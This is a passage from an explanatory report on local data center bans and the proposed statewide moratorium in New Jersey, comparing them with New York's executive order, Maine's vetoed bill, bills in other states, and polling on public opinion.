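The company also argues that the ban restricts free speech, since data centers carry emails, searches and social media. Ronald Chen, a constitutional scholar at Rutgers Law School, told Janoski that this argument was unlikely to succeed. If a court accepted it, he said, the First Amendment would protect "virtually every utility". Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group, made a similar point in a November brief supporting the township. EPIC, a privacy group that joined the brief, says Tech Justice Law filed it on behalf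 of law professors and several groups, including the Pinelands Alliance.

Hexa's claims under state law look stronger. New Jersey courts expect public bodies to "turn square corners", meaning to deal fairly with the people they regulate. Hexa says it was willing to meet the draft standards, which the council then abandoned. It also quotes Mayor Gregory Wolfe promising in March, before there was a ban, to "deny any applications for that use", which a judge may consider unfair.

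### The dispute over a missing certificate

The ban's effect on Hexa's site may depend mainly on whether the company's April application was complete. Under state law, a town normally has to judge an application by the rules in force when the developer submitted it. In *Dunbar Homes v. Zoning Board of Adjustment of Franklin Township* (2018), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that this protection applies only if the application includes everything the town requires. Hexa applied two weeks before the council adopted the ban. If its application was complete, the company could argue that the 2025 rules still apply and that data centers are a permitted use.

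Hexa's land is in the Pinelands, where a local board can't treat an application as complete without a Certificate of Filing from the Pinelands Commission. The company had a certificate for its warehouses and says it didn't need another. The Commission says Hexa needs an amended one, and Hexa appealed that position separately at the end of June. McKillop estimates that the certificate issue could affect seven of the 20 claims. The appeal could therefore matter more than the free speech argument.

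Monroe moved the lawsuit to federal court in July and asked the court to dismiss it. Hexa asked the judge, Edward Kiel, to return most of the state claims to state court, as reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Monroe Township has requested the dismissal of a $300 million lawsuit* (2026). The township plans to ask for the same if Kiel dismisses the federal claims, so a state judge will probably decide the land-use questions. The case was still pending on December 2, and there seems to be no public report of a ruling on the dismissal request or the separate appeal.

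Hexa's demand for $300 million seems very ambitious, since the company can still pursue its warehouses and so hasn't lost all use of the land. Tech Justice Law says Hexa also had no tenant for the data center. If Hexa wins, an order to reconsider the application is a more realistic outcome.

### Andover and Montgomery

National Land Developers sued Andover on July 10. WRNJ's *Developer files lawsuit challenging Andover Township data center ordinance* reports that the township's ban repealed two earlier ordinances that had allowed and regulated data centers. As in Monroe, officials were working on standards shortly before they chose a ban.

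The lawsuit has an unusual weakness in that the landowner isn't part of it and plans to build a warehouse, according to letters described in Insider NJ's *A Rocky Date with Data in Andover*. Andover asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because nobody had served the town with the complaint. Hayes didn't list Andover among the pending cases in December, so the suit may be over, but no outlet seems to have reported the result.

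Montgomery's township committee unanimously banned data centers and detention centers in June, over the objections of a lawyer for E. Kahn Development (Preston, 2026, *A New Jersey Town Draws a Line Against the AI Boom*). The company owns a former Johnson & Johnson campus there. It sued on July 31, claiming officials had no valid reason for the ban, according to The Montgomery News. Hayes reports that Kahn is also seeking $300 million and had an application pending when the ban passed. If that application was complete, Kahn may have a better argument than Hexa about which rules apply.

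### Can a town exclude a whole industry?

Stephen Steglik, the mayor of Mount Laurel, told Hayes that towns "technically cannot ban specific types of industry". Hayes found that Steglik and his running mate had received $6,500 from an engineering firm that works on data centers in other states. Steglik says the firm never approached the township about building one.

The mayor's statement is too broad. In *Duffcon Concrete Products v. Borough of Cresskill* (1949), the New Jersey Supreme Court allowed a small borough to exclude heavy industry entirely. Courts presume that a zoning ordinance is valid unless a challenger shows that it is arbitrary or unreasonable. In the best-known exception, the same court ruled in 1975 that Steglik's own township, Mount Laurel, could not use zoning to keep out affordable housing, but data centers have no similar protection.

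Cresskill has now banned data centers, and the 1949 case would help it defend the ban. But the judges in that case also considered the surrounding region, which had land better suited to heavy industry. A developer could argue that this reasoning fails if every nearby town has a ban. One town's ban is easy to defend while there are sites elsewhere, so the campaign's legal position could eventually weaken as more towns pass bans. That seems some way off, since more than 400 municipalities still have no ban.

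Dziobek says developers have sued only where a project was proposed before the ban, and the lawsuits so far support this. He advises towns to act before anyone proposes a project. Beth McManus, a land-use planner who has worked for towns across the state, told Hayes that a town could lose in court if it hasn't analyzed why data centers are unsuitable for it. Councils that copied a neighboring town's ordinance and passed it in two meetings may have little analysis to present.

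Courts elsewhere have sided with both local governments and developers, under different state laws. A federal court largely dismissed a developer's challenge to Nashville's moratorium (Akers, *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*). In North Carolina, a judge exempted a developer that had already spent $11 million from a county's one-year pause (Law360, *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*). Timing and money already spent could also matter in New Jersey.

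### Manchester and the Pinelands plan

The Pinelands Commission's plan has no rule specifically for data centers, but it limits where large buildings can go. Yeh (2026), in *Are the New Jersey Pinelands safe from data centers?*, explains that only Regional Growth Areas and Pinelands Towns could hold a hyperscale center. Even there, a town has to permit the use in its own zoning, and only Monroe and Manchester ever did, on one or two lots each. Yeh sees a risk that a town will commit its existing water allocation to a data center, and also notes that the plan doesn't address constant low-frequency sound.

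In August 2025, Manchester's council added data centers to the redevelopment plan for two lots off South Hope Chapel Road, beside a retirement community. Manchester Township's public notice, *An Ordinance of the Township of Manchester* (2025), gives only the block and lot numbers in its title, so a resident skimming the notices would have had no reason to read it.

A year later, residents heard rumors that a developer was interested, and many came to a council meeting. The Pinelands Alliance's separate *Petition* to the council has collected 2,640 signatures. On August 24 the council introduced an ordinance to repeal the 2025 change and ban data centers throughout the township (Manchester Township, 2026). The Alliance's appeal to Sherrill has nearly four times as many signatures but has achieved much less, which may explain why campaigners have put so much effort into towns.

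The council scheduled its final vote for September 14, and the township attorney expected the ban to take effect in early October, according to a Patch report reposted by Capitol Releases. No one seems to have reported the result, but Manchester is on the Alliance's October list of bans. If the list is right, no town in the Pinelands now has zoning that permits a data center.

### What a town can't control

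A local ban cannot stop a data center in the next town. Millville, Deerfield, Franklin and Pittsgrove are on the Alliance's list, but all four border Vineland, which is not on the list and where DataOne is building a data center. Residents of the four towns can keep data centers out of their own towns, but they share an aquifer and the regional air with the DataOne center. They also pay the same PJM capacity price as everyone else in the state.

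Secaucus and Kinnelon, where companies want to build, aren't on the October list either. As other towns ban data centers, the remaining ones may be able to demand more from developers, which gives a town with a tight budget a reason not to pass a ban. Local bans could therefore push data centers towards the towns that most need the money rather than those with the most water or the fewest people nearby.

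A council can also amend or repeal its own ban. A Medford official who voted for the town's ban in June pointed out that the council could amend it at any time to allow data centers in the redevelopment district, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Monroe went from permitting data centers to banning them in just over 13 months, and a future council could reverse the ban about as quickly.

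## What has happened in other states that tried a moratorium?

New York was the first state to pause new data centers statewide, and it still seems to be the only one. Its pause is much narrower than the one the petition seeks. Governor Kathy Hochul stopped one state agency from issuing certain permits to very large centers, but towns can still approve those centers. Maine's legislature passed a broader pause, but the governor vetoed it. Bills in at least six other states failed. There is almost no evidence yet on whether a pause drives projects elsewhere.

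### New York's bill shrinks from three years to one

New York's campaigners also began by asking for a three-year moratorium. In February 2026, State Senator Liz Krueger and Assemblymember Anna Kelles proposed freezing both state and local data center approvals for that period (French, 2026, *New York Democrats propose sweeping pause on data center construction*). Kelles had already led a successful campaign for a 2022 moratorium on cryptocurrency mining powered by fossil fuels, according to MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation.

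The three-year bill made no progress that spring. In the last week of the session, lawmakers turned instead to the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which proposed a one-year pause. Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie called it a compromise with advocates who had wanted three years, according to WAMC's *New York to adopt nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026). The bill passed on June 4, by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*.

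The campaigners gave up two years of the pause and also accepted limits on its scope. Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor's Approval* explains that the pause would apply only to permits from New York's Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) for new centers of 20 MW or more. Towns and other state agencies could keep issuing approvals, and projects already under construction would be exempt.

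The bill's permanent parts are more ambitious. Large data centers would have to cover any increase in electricity prices that their demand causes, as well as the cost of new equipment. New Jersey's July law has no such protection against higher capacity prices. Centers of 5 MW or more would also have to get a third of their energy from renewable sources starting in 2030, and 90% starting in 2040.

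The timing is odd, however, because the DEC would have 18 months to report on the industry's effects, and the pause could end six months before the report came out. This is a reasonable argument for a longer pause like the petition's, at least if the state starts the study promptly.

### Hochul's executive order

Hochul issued Executive Order No. 62 on July 14 instead of signing the bill. A member of her staff called the legislation complicated and said an order was the fastest way to act while talks with lawmakers continued, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

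Under the order, the DEC must pause any application for a discretionary permit to build or expand a data center that uses, or could use, 50 MW or more. A discretionary permit is one that officials can refuse on the merits. Projects that need only a routine registration or coverage under an existing general permit can still go ahead, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026).

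Hochul exempted facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. The pause also doesn't apply to applications that the DEC had judged complete before July 14.

The order settles several questions that the New Jersey petition and the May letter leave open. Its threshold is based on the power a center could draw, not just what it draws in its first year. The order covers expansions and treats buildings on the same or adjoining sites as one center. An owner could still avoid it by building two 40 MW centers in different towns.

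Hochul's order is stricter than the Legislature's bill in one respect. It has no exemption for projects under construction, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). A half-built center that had never applied for its generator permits, like the one in Vineland, would have to wait for them under the order but not under the bill.

The DEC can also require applicants to state in writing whether their project involves a data center (Kosek and Lee, 2026, *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*). The same requirement would be useful in New Jersey, where developers in Monroe and Manchester got approval for warehouses before pursuing data centers.

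### The study that ends the pause

New York's Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, must prepare a generic environmental impact statement. This is a study of a whole type of development rather than a single project. It must cover energy demand, water, air quality, noise and effects on disadvantaged communities. The department must also hold a public hearing. The pause ends when the department submits the final study and its findings.

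Hochul expects this to take about a year. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause Under Executive Order* (2026) and Foley & Lardner both say the order sets no deadline. Kosek and Lee write that the study is due within 12 months, but they also call one year a target. Developers therefore have no end date to plan around, and the pause could last well past July 2027 if the department is slow.

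Hochul did set dates for most of the other work:

- the state's economic development agency had 60 days to publish a guide for towns negotiating benefits with developers;
- the Department of Public Service had 90 days to report on problems with grid connections;
- the same department must hold a technical conference by December 31, 2026, and publish proposals on large electricity customers by February 12, 2027;
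- the DEC has a year to decide whether its rules on water withdrawals need to change.

This is a much better model for the petitioners than Sherrill's freeze on new rules because it halts permits and assigns the studies to particular agencies.

Hochul's order doesn't settle whether a governor has the power to impose a moratorium. She gave instructions to state agencies and left local governments alone, much as Byrne did in the Pinelands in 1979. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the scope of her authority unsettled. It also asks whether the order is a new regulation adopted without the usual process, and whether developers who have already invested heavily have a right to continue. Sherrill's lawyers would face similar questions under New Jersey law.

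### What has the order stopped?

*N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (Jones, 2026) puts the value of New York's planned data centers at $10 billion. "Halting" is a strong word, because many of the projects were still in early planning. No public report seems to name a project that the order has stopped.

The most likely candidates are five projects described in *Updates on the Cloud* (2026), which the Rockefeller Institute of Government published about a month before the order.

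| Location | Size | Status in early June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Massena | 635 MW | Under review by the local planning board |
| Tonawanda | 300 MW | On hold because of a backlog at the grid operator |
| Lysander | 300 MW | Town had passed a six-month moratorium |
| Ilion | 200 MW | Developer had applied to a state cleanup program |
| Albany | 180 MW | No permit application to the city |

The Tonawanda and Lysander projects faced delays before Hochul acted, and the Albany project had barely begun. The order probably matters most in Massena, where the developer plans 316 diesel generators that would be hard to run without state air permits.

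All five projects are far above 50 MW, so the bill's lower threshold would not have covered any more of them. It would matter for mid-sized centers and for developers who redesign a project to come in at 49 MW. Davis Polk suggests that clients consider restructuring projects to fall below the threshold.

Nobody had sued over New York's pause when Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* came out in July, though the firm thought legal challenges were likely. No lawsuit seems to have been reported since. Perhaps developers with early-stage projects would rather wait a year than sue the state whose permits they need. A company with a signed customer and a half-finished building would have more reason to sue.

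### Is the New York bill still alive?

In August, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, the bill's Senate sponsor, urged Hochul to sign it, according to *Gonzalez urges Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026). She and her supporters rallied again on December 2, the day Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* that the bill was on its way to the governor's desk.

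Hochul could sign the bill, veto it, or sign it on condition that lawmakers agree to changes. Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S* predicted a veto by the end of the year because her order already addresses some of the same concerns. But the firm wrote that soon after she issued the order, before the autumn campaign.

The bill's pause would begin when Hochul signed it. If she did so this month, it would last until December 2027, about five months longer than she expects her own pause to last. The two pauses could overlap, and during that time only the bill would stop centers between 20 and 50 MW.

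The lawmakers' complaint is strongest on the permanent rules. Hochul told agencies to consider ways of making data centers pay for the grid, while the bill would require them to pay. She can also withdraw her order at any time, but repealing a law would take another vote of the Legislature.

### Maine's veto

Maine came closer to the kind of halt the petition describes. The Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307* would have barred state agencies and towns from accepting applications or issuing permits for data centers of 20 MW or more until November 1, 2027, about 18 months after lawmakers passed the bill in April 2026.

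A council of state officials, utilities and outside groups would have studied the industry at a cost of $95,000 and reported by February 1, 2027. This timing was more sensible than New York's, because lawmakers would have had nine months to act on the report before the pause ended.

Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on April 24 because it didn't exempt a $550 million data center at the former Androscoggin paper mill in Jay. She said she would have signed it with that exemption. In her veto letter, published by the Maine Governor's Office (2026), she wrote that a moratorium was "appropriate" given what massive data centers had done to the environment and electricity rates in other states.

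The mill closed in 2023, and the town had spent two years working on the project. Mills expected it to create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. The developers planned to reuse the mill's buildings, water system and electrical equipment, and she thought this would avoid the problems that worried lawmakers.

The Maine Legislature failed to override Mills's veto. The House voted 72 to 65 for the bill but needed 92 votes, according to the Maine House of Representatives' *Roll Call No. 828V* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Representative Melanie Sachs, then suggested that Mills could order her own freeze on state agency permits, according to The Maine Monitor's *Jay data center can proceed after clearing legislative hurdle*. Mills only set up a study council, as described in the Maine Governor's Office's *Governor Mills Signs Executive Order to Establish Maine Data Center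 Advisory Council*. Eleven weeks after Sachs's suggestion, Hochul ordered a similar freeze in New York.

By June 12, the project that Mills wanted to protect was on hold anyway and its intended operator, Sentinel Data Centers, had pulled out, according to Connecticut Public's *Developer halts plans for data center at former Jay paper mill* (2026). Baxtel's *Sentinel*, a trade directory entry, reports that the mill's owner has since revived the plan with the same company and applied for new permits, but no news outlet in Maine seems to have confirmed this.

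Maine lost its moratorium over a data center that might never open. Mills can't fairly be blamed for not predicting that, since the project was under contract and had several permits when she wrote. A lawmaker drafting a New Jersey moratorium should probably expect at least one town to ask for an exemption, and should decide in advance how to respond. A general rule, such as New York's cutoff for completed applications, would be easier to defend than an exemption for one favored project.

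### How the petition compares

| Proposal | Length | Threshold | Exemptions | Legal instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York order | Until the state finishes its study, probably about a year | 50 MW | Manufacturing, research, education and medical care; applications complete before July 14 | Executive order, in force |
| New York bill | One year | 20 MW | Similar uses; projects under construction | Law, if the governor signs |
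| Maine bill | Until November 1, 2027 | 20 MW | None for the Jay project | Law, vetoed |
| New Jersey petition | Three years | "Large-scale", undefined | None mentioned | Action by the governor, unspecified |

The petition asks for a three-year moratorium, about twice as long as the one Maine's lawmakers approved and three times as long as the one New York's approved. Both legislatures have Democratic majorities and were willing to pass a pause, but only a shorter one, so three years looks difficult to pass in New Jersey. It might still be a useful opening demand, since New York's campaigners also started by asking for three years and lawmakers there passed a one-year pause.

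A moratorium's scope may be a bigger obstacle to its adoption than its length. Maine's bill and New York's February bill would both have stopped local approvals, and neither became law. Hochul's order doesn't stop local approvals. If Sherrill had already issued the same order, Vineland's planning board could still have approved DataOne's power plant in August, but the company would have had to wait for any discretionary state permits.

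### Were there really bills in 11 states?

The petition's figure was accurate. Around March, MultiState counted 14 bills in 11 states, which may be where the figure came from. None of those bills had passed a legislative chamber at that point.

The number has since grown to 15 states, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited in North Dakota Legislative Council's *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development* (2026), a July memo for that state's lawmakers. Lists differ because some include related measures. For example, Reuters' *Factbox-A dozen US states weigh data center curbs; Maine governor vetoes bill* (2026) includes a Michigan resolution to pause tax incentives, which wouldn't have stopped construction. However, Michigan also had bills to pause approvals.

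The proposals varied widely in length and in the size of data center they covered. Illinois's was for three months, while Vermont's would have lasted about four years. Oklahoma's covered only data centers of 100 MW or more, and South Carolina's started at 5 MW.

By July, only the legislatures of Maine and New York had passed a moratorium bill. Bills had failed in Maryland, Minnesota, New Hampshire, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Wisconsin, and Virginia's had effectively failed for the year. Because a single legislator can introduce a bill, the petition's figure is good evidence of interest in a moratorium but poor evidence that states are adopting them.

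Some of the states that rejected a pause passed other rules instead. Oklahoma now requires separate electricity terms for customers of 75 MW or more, with contracts of at least ten years. South Dakota requires data centers of 10 MW or more to cover the costs of serving them, and bars the state government from limiting local governments' power to restrict or ban data centers. New Jersey now has a fairly similar combination of special electricity rates and local bans.

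Virginia is the most relevant state for New Jersey because its data center industry is so large. A Democratic lawmaker from Loudoun County, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, proposed barring towns and counties from giving final approval to new ones until certain conditions on grid connections were met. The pause could therefore have ended once there was enough grid capacity. This makes more sense than a fixed term if electricity is the main concern, but it would do little about water or noise. The Legislature was more interested in money, and budget negotiators debated whether to end the industry's sales tax exemption.

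Pennsylvania's bill is the closest to the petition. It would impose a three-year moratorium on "high impact" data centers, with a threshold of 25 MW, and let municipalities prohibit data centers. As of June, the bill had been introduced but had gone no further. If it passed, New Jersey developers would lose their most obvious alternative, which would make a pause in New Jersey more effective.

### A national moratorium

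Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has called for a nationwide moratorium, with some support from other progressives, according to MultiState. The main weakness of a pause in New Jersey is that developers could choose another state, which a national pause would prevent. They could still go abroad, though that would be harder for data centers that need to be near American customers.

A federal moratorium also seems unlikely soon. It would need either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress, and the Trump administration broadly supports data centers as a way to keep the United States ahead in AI. Statewide bills have struggled even where the sponsor belonged to the majority party. For now, the petitioners can't count on federal action to stop projects from moving to other states.

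### Does a pause move projects to other states?

Ken Pokalsky of New York's Business Council opposed the state's moratorium bill, warning of "significant adverse economic development impacts", News From The States reported. Ed Nadeau, president of the state's pipe trades union, worried about lost construction jobs, though he didn't object to the rest of the bill. These fears are reasonable, but nobody seems to have measured how a statewide pause affects where developers build.

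It is too early to know much about the effects of New York's order, which is less than five months old, because a large data center takes years to plan. New York was also not a leading market before the order, partly because its commercial electricity prices are the second highest in North America, according to a JLL report cited by Jones. If a developer gives up on the state in 2027, it will be hard to know whether the pause or electricity prices were the reason.

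Counting withdrawn projects would be misleading too. By May 2026, developers had asked to connect nearly 12,000 MW of data centers to New York's grid, and some of those requests were probably duplicates. A company that drops a New York request and builds in Ohio may have preferred Ohio all along. A better test would compare similar projects just above and below 50 MW, or follow particular developers for a few years.

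Lawyers seem to expect at least some developers to stay. Thompson Hine warned that delayed projects could further crowd the queue for grid connections once New York resumes permitting, which assumes that their developers will still be there. Davis Polk suggested smaller projects, which would also let developers stay. Developers can also leave when there is no moratorium, as Sentinel did when it withdrew from the Jay project just after the state decided against one.

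Developers could probably leave New Jersey more easily than New York, since they could go to Pennsylvania and stay on PJM's grid. They are also more likely to leave over a three-year pause than a one-year pause. A company might use a year's delay to finish its designs and arrange its power supply, but few customers for AI computing would wait until 2029.

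## Who supports a moratorium in New Jersey, and who opposes it?

Most New Jersey residents don't want new data centers, and about two-thirds of voters support halting construction until there are more power plants. But there seems to be no public poll on a three-year pause, and many voters would accept data centers under strict rules. Environmental groups lead the campaign for a moratorium, while business groups and developers want construction to continue. Officials whose towns have banned data centers disagree about whether the state should stop them everywhere.

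### What the polls found

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Margin of error | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairleigh Dickinson University (FDU) | March 20–28 | 805 registered voters | 3.4 points | 65% favor a ban on new data centers until more power plants can be built |
| Stockton University | April 21–27 | 642 registered voters | 3.9 points | 56% would support a ban in their own town |
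| Rutgers-Eagleton | September 24–27 | 1,004 adults | 4.1 points | 72% oppose a data center in their own town, and 62% oppose one in the state |

The FDU pollsters began with a long introduction, which InsiderNJ's *FDU Poll* prints in full. They told voters that New Jersey uses more electricity than it generates, that new data centers are thought to be vital to the state's economy, and that low supply and high demand have raised bills. They then listed four possible responses and let people support as many as they liked. The first was "Ban the construction of new data centers, until more power plants can be built?"

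The data center ban got support from 69% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans and 60% of independents. New gas plants were more popular, at 76%, and renewable plants were about as popular as the ban, at 67%.

The International Union of Operating Engineers, whose members run heavy construction equipment and would help build any new power plants, sponsored the questions. FDU says it alone decided the wording. The introduction probably raised support for the ban somewhat, since respondents heard that data centers were to blame for higher bills just before they were asked about the ban. The pollsters didn't mention that most of the data centers raising New Jersey's bills are in other states, so a ban in New Jersey would have little effect on bills before 2030. Some people who said yes might have answered differently had they known this.

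According to Stockton University's *AI and Data Centers* (2026), pollsters noted that some towns had proposed local bans on data centers and asked, "Would you support or oppose such a ban in the town where you live?" Of those polled, 22% were opposed and 21% were unsure. Stockton University's *Stockton Poll* reports support from 64% of Democrats, 54% of independents and 46% of Republicans.

The same voters were much less hostile to data centers when Stockton asked what the state should do. Given three approaches, 46% chose to encourage data centers with strict rules on energy and the environment, 12% to encourage them with fewer rules, and 35% to discourage them altogether. Since 58% wanted the state to encourage data centers and 56% wanted a ban in their own town, at least 14% must have wanted both.

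In April, 44% of voters had also heard not much or nothing at all about the growth of AI data centers in New Jersey. Stockton's sample included only 35 people from the region it calls South, too few to judge opinion in the part of the state the Pinelands Alliance worries about most.

### Later polls

The autumn polls found strong opposition to data centers. The Rutgers-Eagleton Poll's *More Than Half of New Jerseyans Say Data Center Costs Outweigh the Benefits* (2026) reports that 55% of adults thought the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits, and only 11% thought the opposite. Republicans were the least opposed, but only 34% of them would support a data center in their own town, compared with 19% of independents and 14% of Democrats. Adults under 35, who use AI tools the most, were also the most opposed to data centers in the state, at 73%.

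The Rutgers interviews began two days after the DEP announced its fine against DataOne and about two weeks after the diesel spill in Secaucus. News of these events may have raised opposition slightly.

New Jersey Globe's *Polling* (2026) reports that in another Stockton poll, released on October 28, 65% of voters opposed data centers in their own communities but were evenly divided about building them elsewhere. The university's announcement, reposted by Targeted News Service, shows that "elsewhere" meant the country as a whole. Rutgers also found that opposition falls with distance, though 62% still opposed data centers anywhere in New Jersey.

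The pollsters asked different questions, so the 56%, 72% and 65% figures do not establish a trend. People more readily say they oppose a data center than that they want their town to outlaw it, and the 56% comes from the poll in which a fifth of voters were unsure.

### Why no poll matches the petition

The petition asks the governor to stop large data centers for three years while the state studies them and writes rules. FDU's question covered data centers of every size and tied the ban to new power plants, which might take two years or ten. *Most NJ voters want temporary halt to building data centers, poll finds* (Friedman, 2026) fairly calls this a temporary moratorium, though the question used the word "ban" and gave no end date. Stockton's April question was about one town and also gave no end date. Rutgers asked whether people oppose data centers, not whether the state should halt them,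 and a resident could oppose a data center but still want the town to decide.

A poll on Long Island came closer to the petition's wording. Clukey (2026), in *Long Islanders support data center moratorium, poll reveals*, reports that nearly half of residents backed a one-year pause on large data centers, and that supporters outnumbered opponents. Long Island has a different grid, so the result doesn't transfer directly to New Jersey. Still, it suggests that a New Jersey poll on a three-year moratorium would find more support than opposition, though support might not reach 65%.

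Campaigners have used both spring polls. The coalition cited FDU's in the May letter, and Ben Dziobek of Climate Revolution Action Network told Hayes that Sherrill needs to "start looking at the polls" because people in both parties want action. He is right about that, but when Stockton made voters choose, the largest group picked an option quite close to Sherrill's policy, or at least to a stricter version of it.

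### What the signatures can show

The petition has nearly 10,000 signatures, about one for every 950 residents. People who haven't signed don't necessarily disagree with it. If 62% of the state's more than seven million adults oppose data centers in New Jersey, only about one opponent in 450 has signed. Most of the others have probably never seen the petition.

A signature count can't measure public opinion because the signers choose themselves and nobody can sign against the petition. FDU's poll of 805 voters is a much better guide to what the average voter thinks, even though the petition has about twelve times as many names. The signatures are better evidence of commitment, because a person who tells a pollster that data centers are bad may never think about them again, while someone who found the petition and left a comment might come to a hearing. Several thousand such people can matter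 a lot in local politics, as councils across the state have found.

### The coalition

The groups behind the May letter include environmental, civil rights, faith and union organizations, but the environmental groups have made most of the public arguments. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Dozens of N.J. organizations ask Gov. Sherrill to ban new data centers*, Matt Smith, the New Jersey director of Food & Water Watch, complained that residents are paying the price "while Big Tech rakes in the riches."

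The members don't all seem to want the same thing. The Pinelands Alliance's petition calls for statewide standards on siting and noise, which assumes that developers will eventually build more data centers. Smith goes further in Food & Water Watch's *Gov. Sherrill's Data Center Plan is Totally Inadequate* (2026), arguing that it is a question of "if – not how" the industry can ever operate sustainably in the state. If it can't, the pause would become a permanent ban, so opponents could reasonably ask whether they are being offered a pause or a ban.

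In the same statement, Food & Water Watch describes the May letter as a call for a three-year moratorium, although the letter sets no fixed term.

The unions in the coalition are two locals of the Communications Workers of America. In New Jersey, that union represents many state employees but few construction workers, so its members have less to lose from a pause than electricians or pipefitters do.

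Governor Sherrill's spokesman told Hayes that the Sierra Club and New Jersey Citizen Action, both well-known progressive groups, have backed her legislative approach. That doesn't mean they oppose a moratorium, since a group can welcome a reporting law and still want a pause.

### Pallone's national moratorium

Frank Pallone, who represents part of central New Jersey in Congress and is the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called at a June 24 committee meeting for a national moratorium on AI data centers. He wants it to last until Congress can make sure that data centers don't harm "our nation's air, water, and power bills" (Knapp, 2026, *U.S. Rep Frank Pallone backs national moratorium on AI data centers*). He also cited an estimate that data centers could use more than 15% of the country's electricity by 2030.

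Pallone's statement helps the petitioners politically, but he didn't endorse their request. He asked Congress to act, not Sherrill, and he didn't propose a three-year term. Like the national pause that Bernie Sanders wants, his proposal would keep developers from moving to another state but would be hard to pass.

### The case for building

Developers and their supporters argue that data centers bring jobs and tax revenue, reuse old industrial sites, and put little strain on schools or emergency services. The last point matters in New Jersey, where towns depend heavily on property taxes and spend much of the money on schools. Unlike a new housing development, a data center pays taxes while bringing almost no new residents whose children need schooling.

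Andover's mayor expected a data center to bring the township $5 million a year, or over $800 for each of its roughly 6,000 residents. A moratorium could delay that money by three years, or cost the township all of it if the developer went elsewhere.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Amazon is turning an old steel mill site in Falls Township, Pennsylvania, just across the Delaware River from New Jersey, into a data center campus of 2 million square feet. Reusing industrial land this way keeps warehouses and data centers off farmland. The site is also close enough to New Jersey to make the threat of losing business to Pennsylvania believable.

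*New Jersey Data Centers at a Crossroads* (McKillop, 2026) reports that the New Jersey Business and Industry Association (NJBIA) testified in favor of the Vineland project and said the state should support AI projects that supply their own power, create jobs and maintain environmental safeguards. DataOne argues that its customers' electricity would cost households nothing because the company would generate it on site. This is a good objection to the petition, which would stop even a clean, self-powered data center on an old factory site.

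Vineland was a poor example, though. When McKillop described the testimony on August 7, DataOne had dozens of generators on the site without permits. Judged by the DEP's later finding, the project failed NJBIA's test on safeguards.

Although NJBIA opposes a moratorium, it reported in its article on the FDU results, *poll finds voters support nearly any solution to bring down electricity costs*, that voters want one until there are more power plants.

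### The building trades

Construction unions have an interest in data centers, but the one that has spoken most clearly in New Jersey hasn't asked for them to be built without conditions. Greg Lalevee runs Local 825 of the Operating Engineers, which sponsored the FDU questions. He said that data center operators "need to show how their facilities will not raise rates" and that, ideally, they would send surplus power to the grid. He thought people would then be a lot more receptive.

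That is closer to Sherrill's position than to the petition's or the developers'. Her plan includes prevailing wages and local hiring, so the building trades have good reason to prefer it to a moratorium. No New Jersey building trades union seems to have taken a public position on the petition.

### Jobs and tax breaks

The economic case for data centers is weakest on permanent jobs, because most of the work is in construction and ends when the building opens. Maine's governor expected the Jay project to create about eight construction jobs for every permanent one.

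New Jersey's tax credits for CoreWeave's Kenilworth center come to about $1.75 million per permanent job. If each job paid $150,000 a year, a single worker would pay roughly $7,500 a year in state income tax, and the state would need more than 200 years to recover the credits from that tax alone. The state will also collect tax on construction wages and perhaps on the company's profits, but that revenue would have to be very large to make up the difference.

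This is a strong argument against the subsidy but a weaker one against data centers, because 50 new jobs are still a benefit when the state doesn't subsidize them. In Stockton's April poll, 72% of voters opposed such tax breaks. The state ended the tax credit program in August, so the economic case for new data centers is better now than it was for CoreWeave's.

Local tax breaks remain, such as Vineland's five-year break for DataOne, which costs the city some of the revenue that is supposed to be the main benefit of hosting a data center. Towns have to negotiate to get that money, and many have little practice doing so.

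### Towns with bans disagree about a statewide pause

About 120 towns have restricted data centers, but they don't necessarily all want Sherrill to impose a moratorium. Hayes asked officials in three towns with bans, and each town gave a different answer.

Daniel Croson, a Republican on Warren's township committee, supports a statewide moratorium and thinks anything less is "too small" until there has been more study. Chris Pollak, the Republican councilman who introduced Jackson's ban, wants more restrictions and oversight but opposes a statewide moratorium, which he called "aggressive off the start." He didn't want to deny data centers to a community that might find them useful. Asbury Park's mayor, a Democrat, doesn't think data centers are right for the state, but he would allow exceptions, perhaps for places with enough land that a data center wouldn't affect their power or water.

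Three officials can't represent 120 towns, but their answers show that supporting a local ban and supporting a state moratorium are separate decisions. Pallone listed Asbury Park among the places in his district trying to halt or restrict data centers, and said that towns there were ahead of Congress "in seeking a moratorium". Asbury Park has a ban within its own borders, but its mayor would let some other towns have data centers.

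A statewide moratorium would change little in a town that already bans data centers. It would mainly affect neighboring towns, so the views of officials there probably depend on how much they worry about a data center in the next town and how much they would mind the state overruling their own council on something else.
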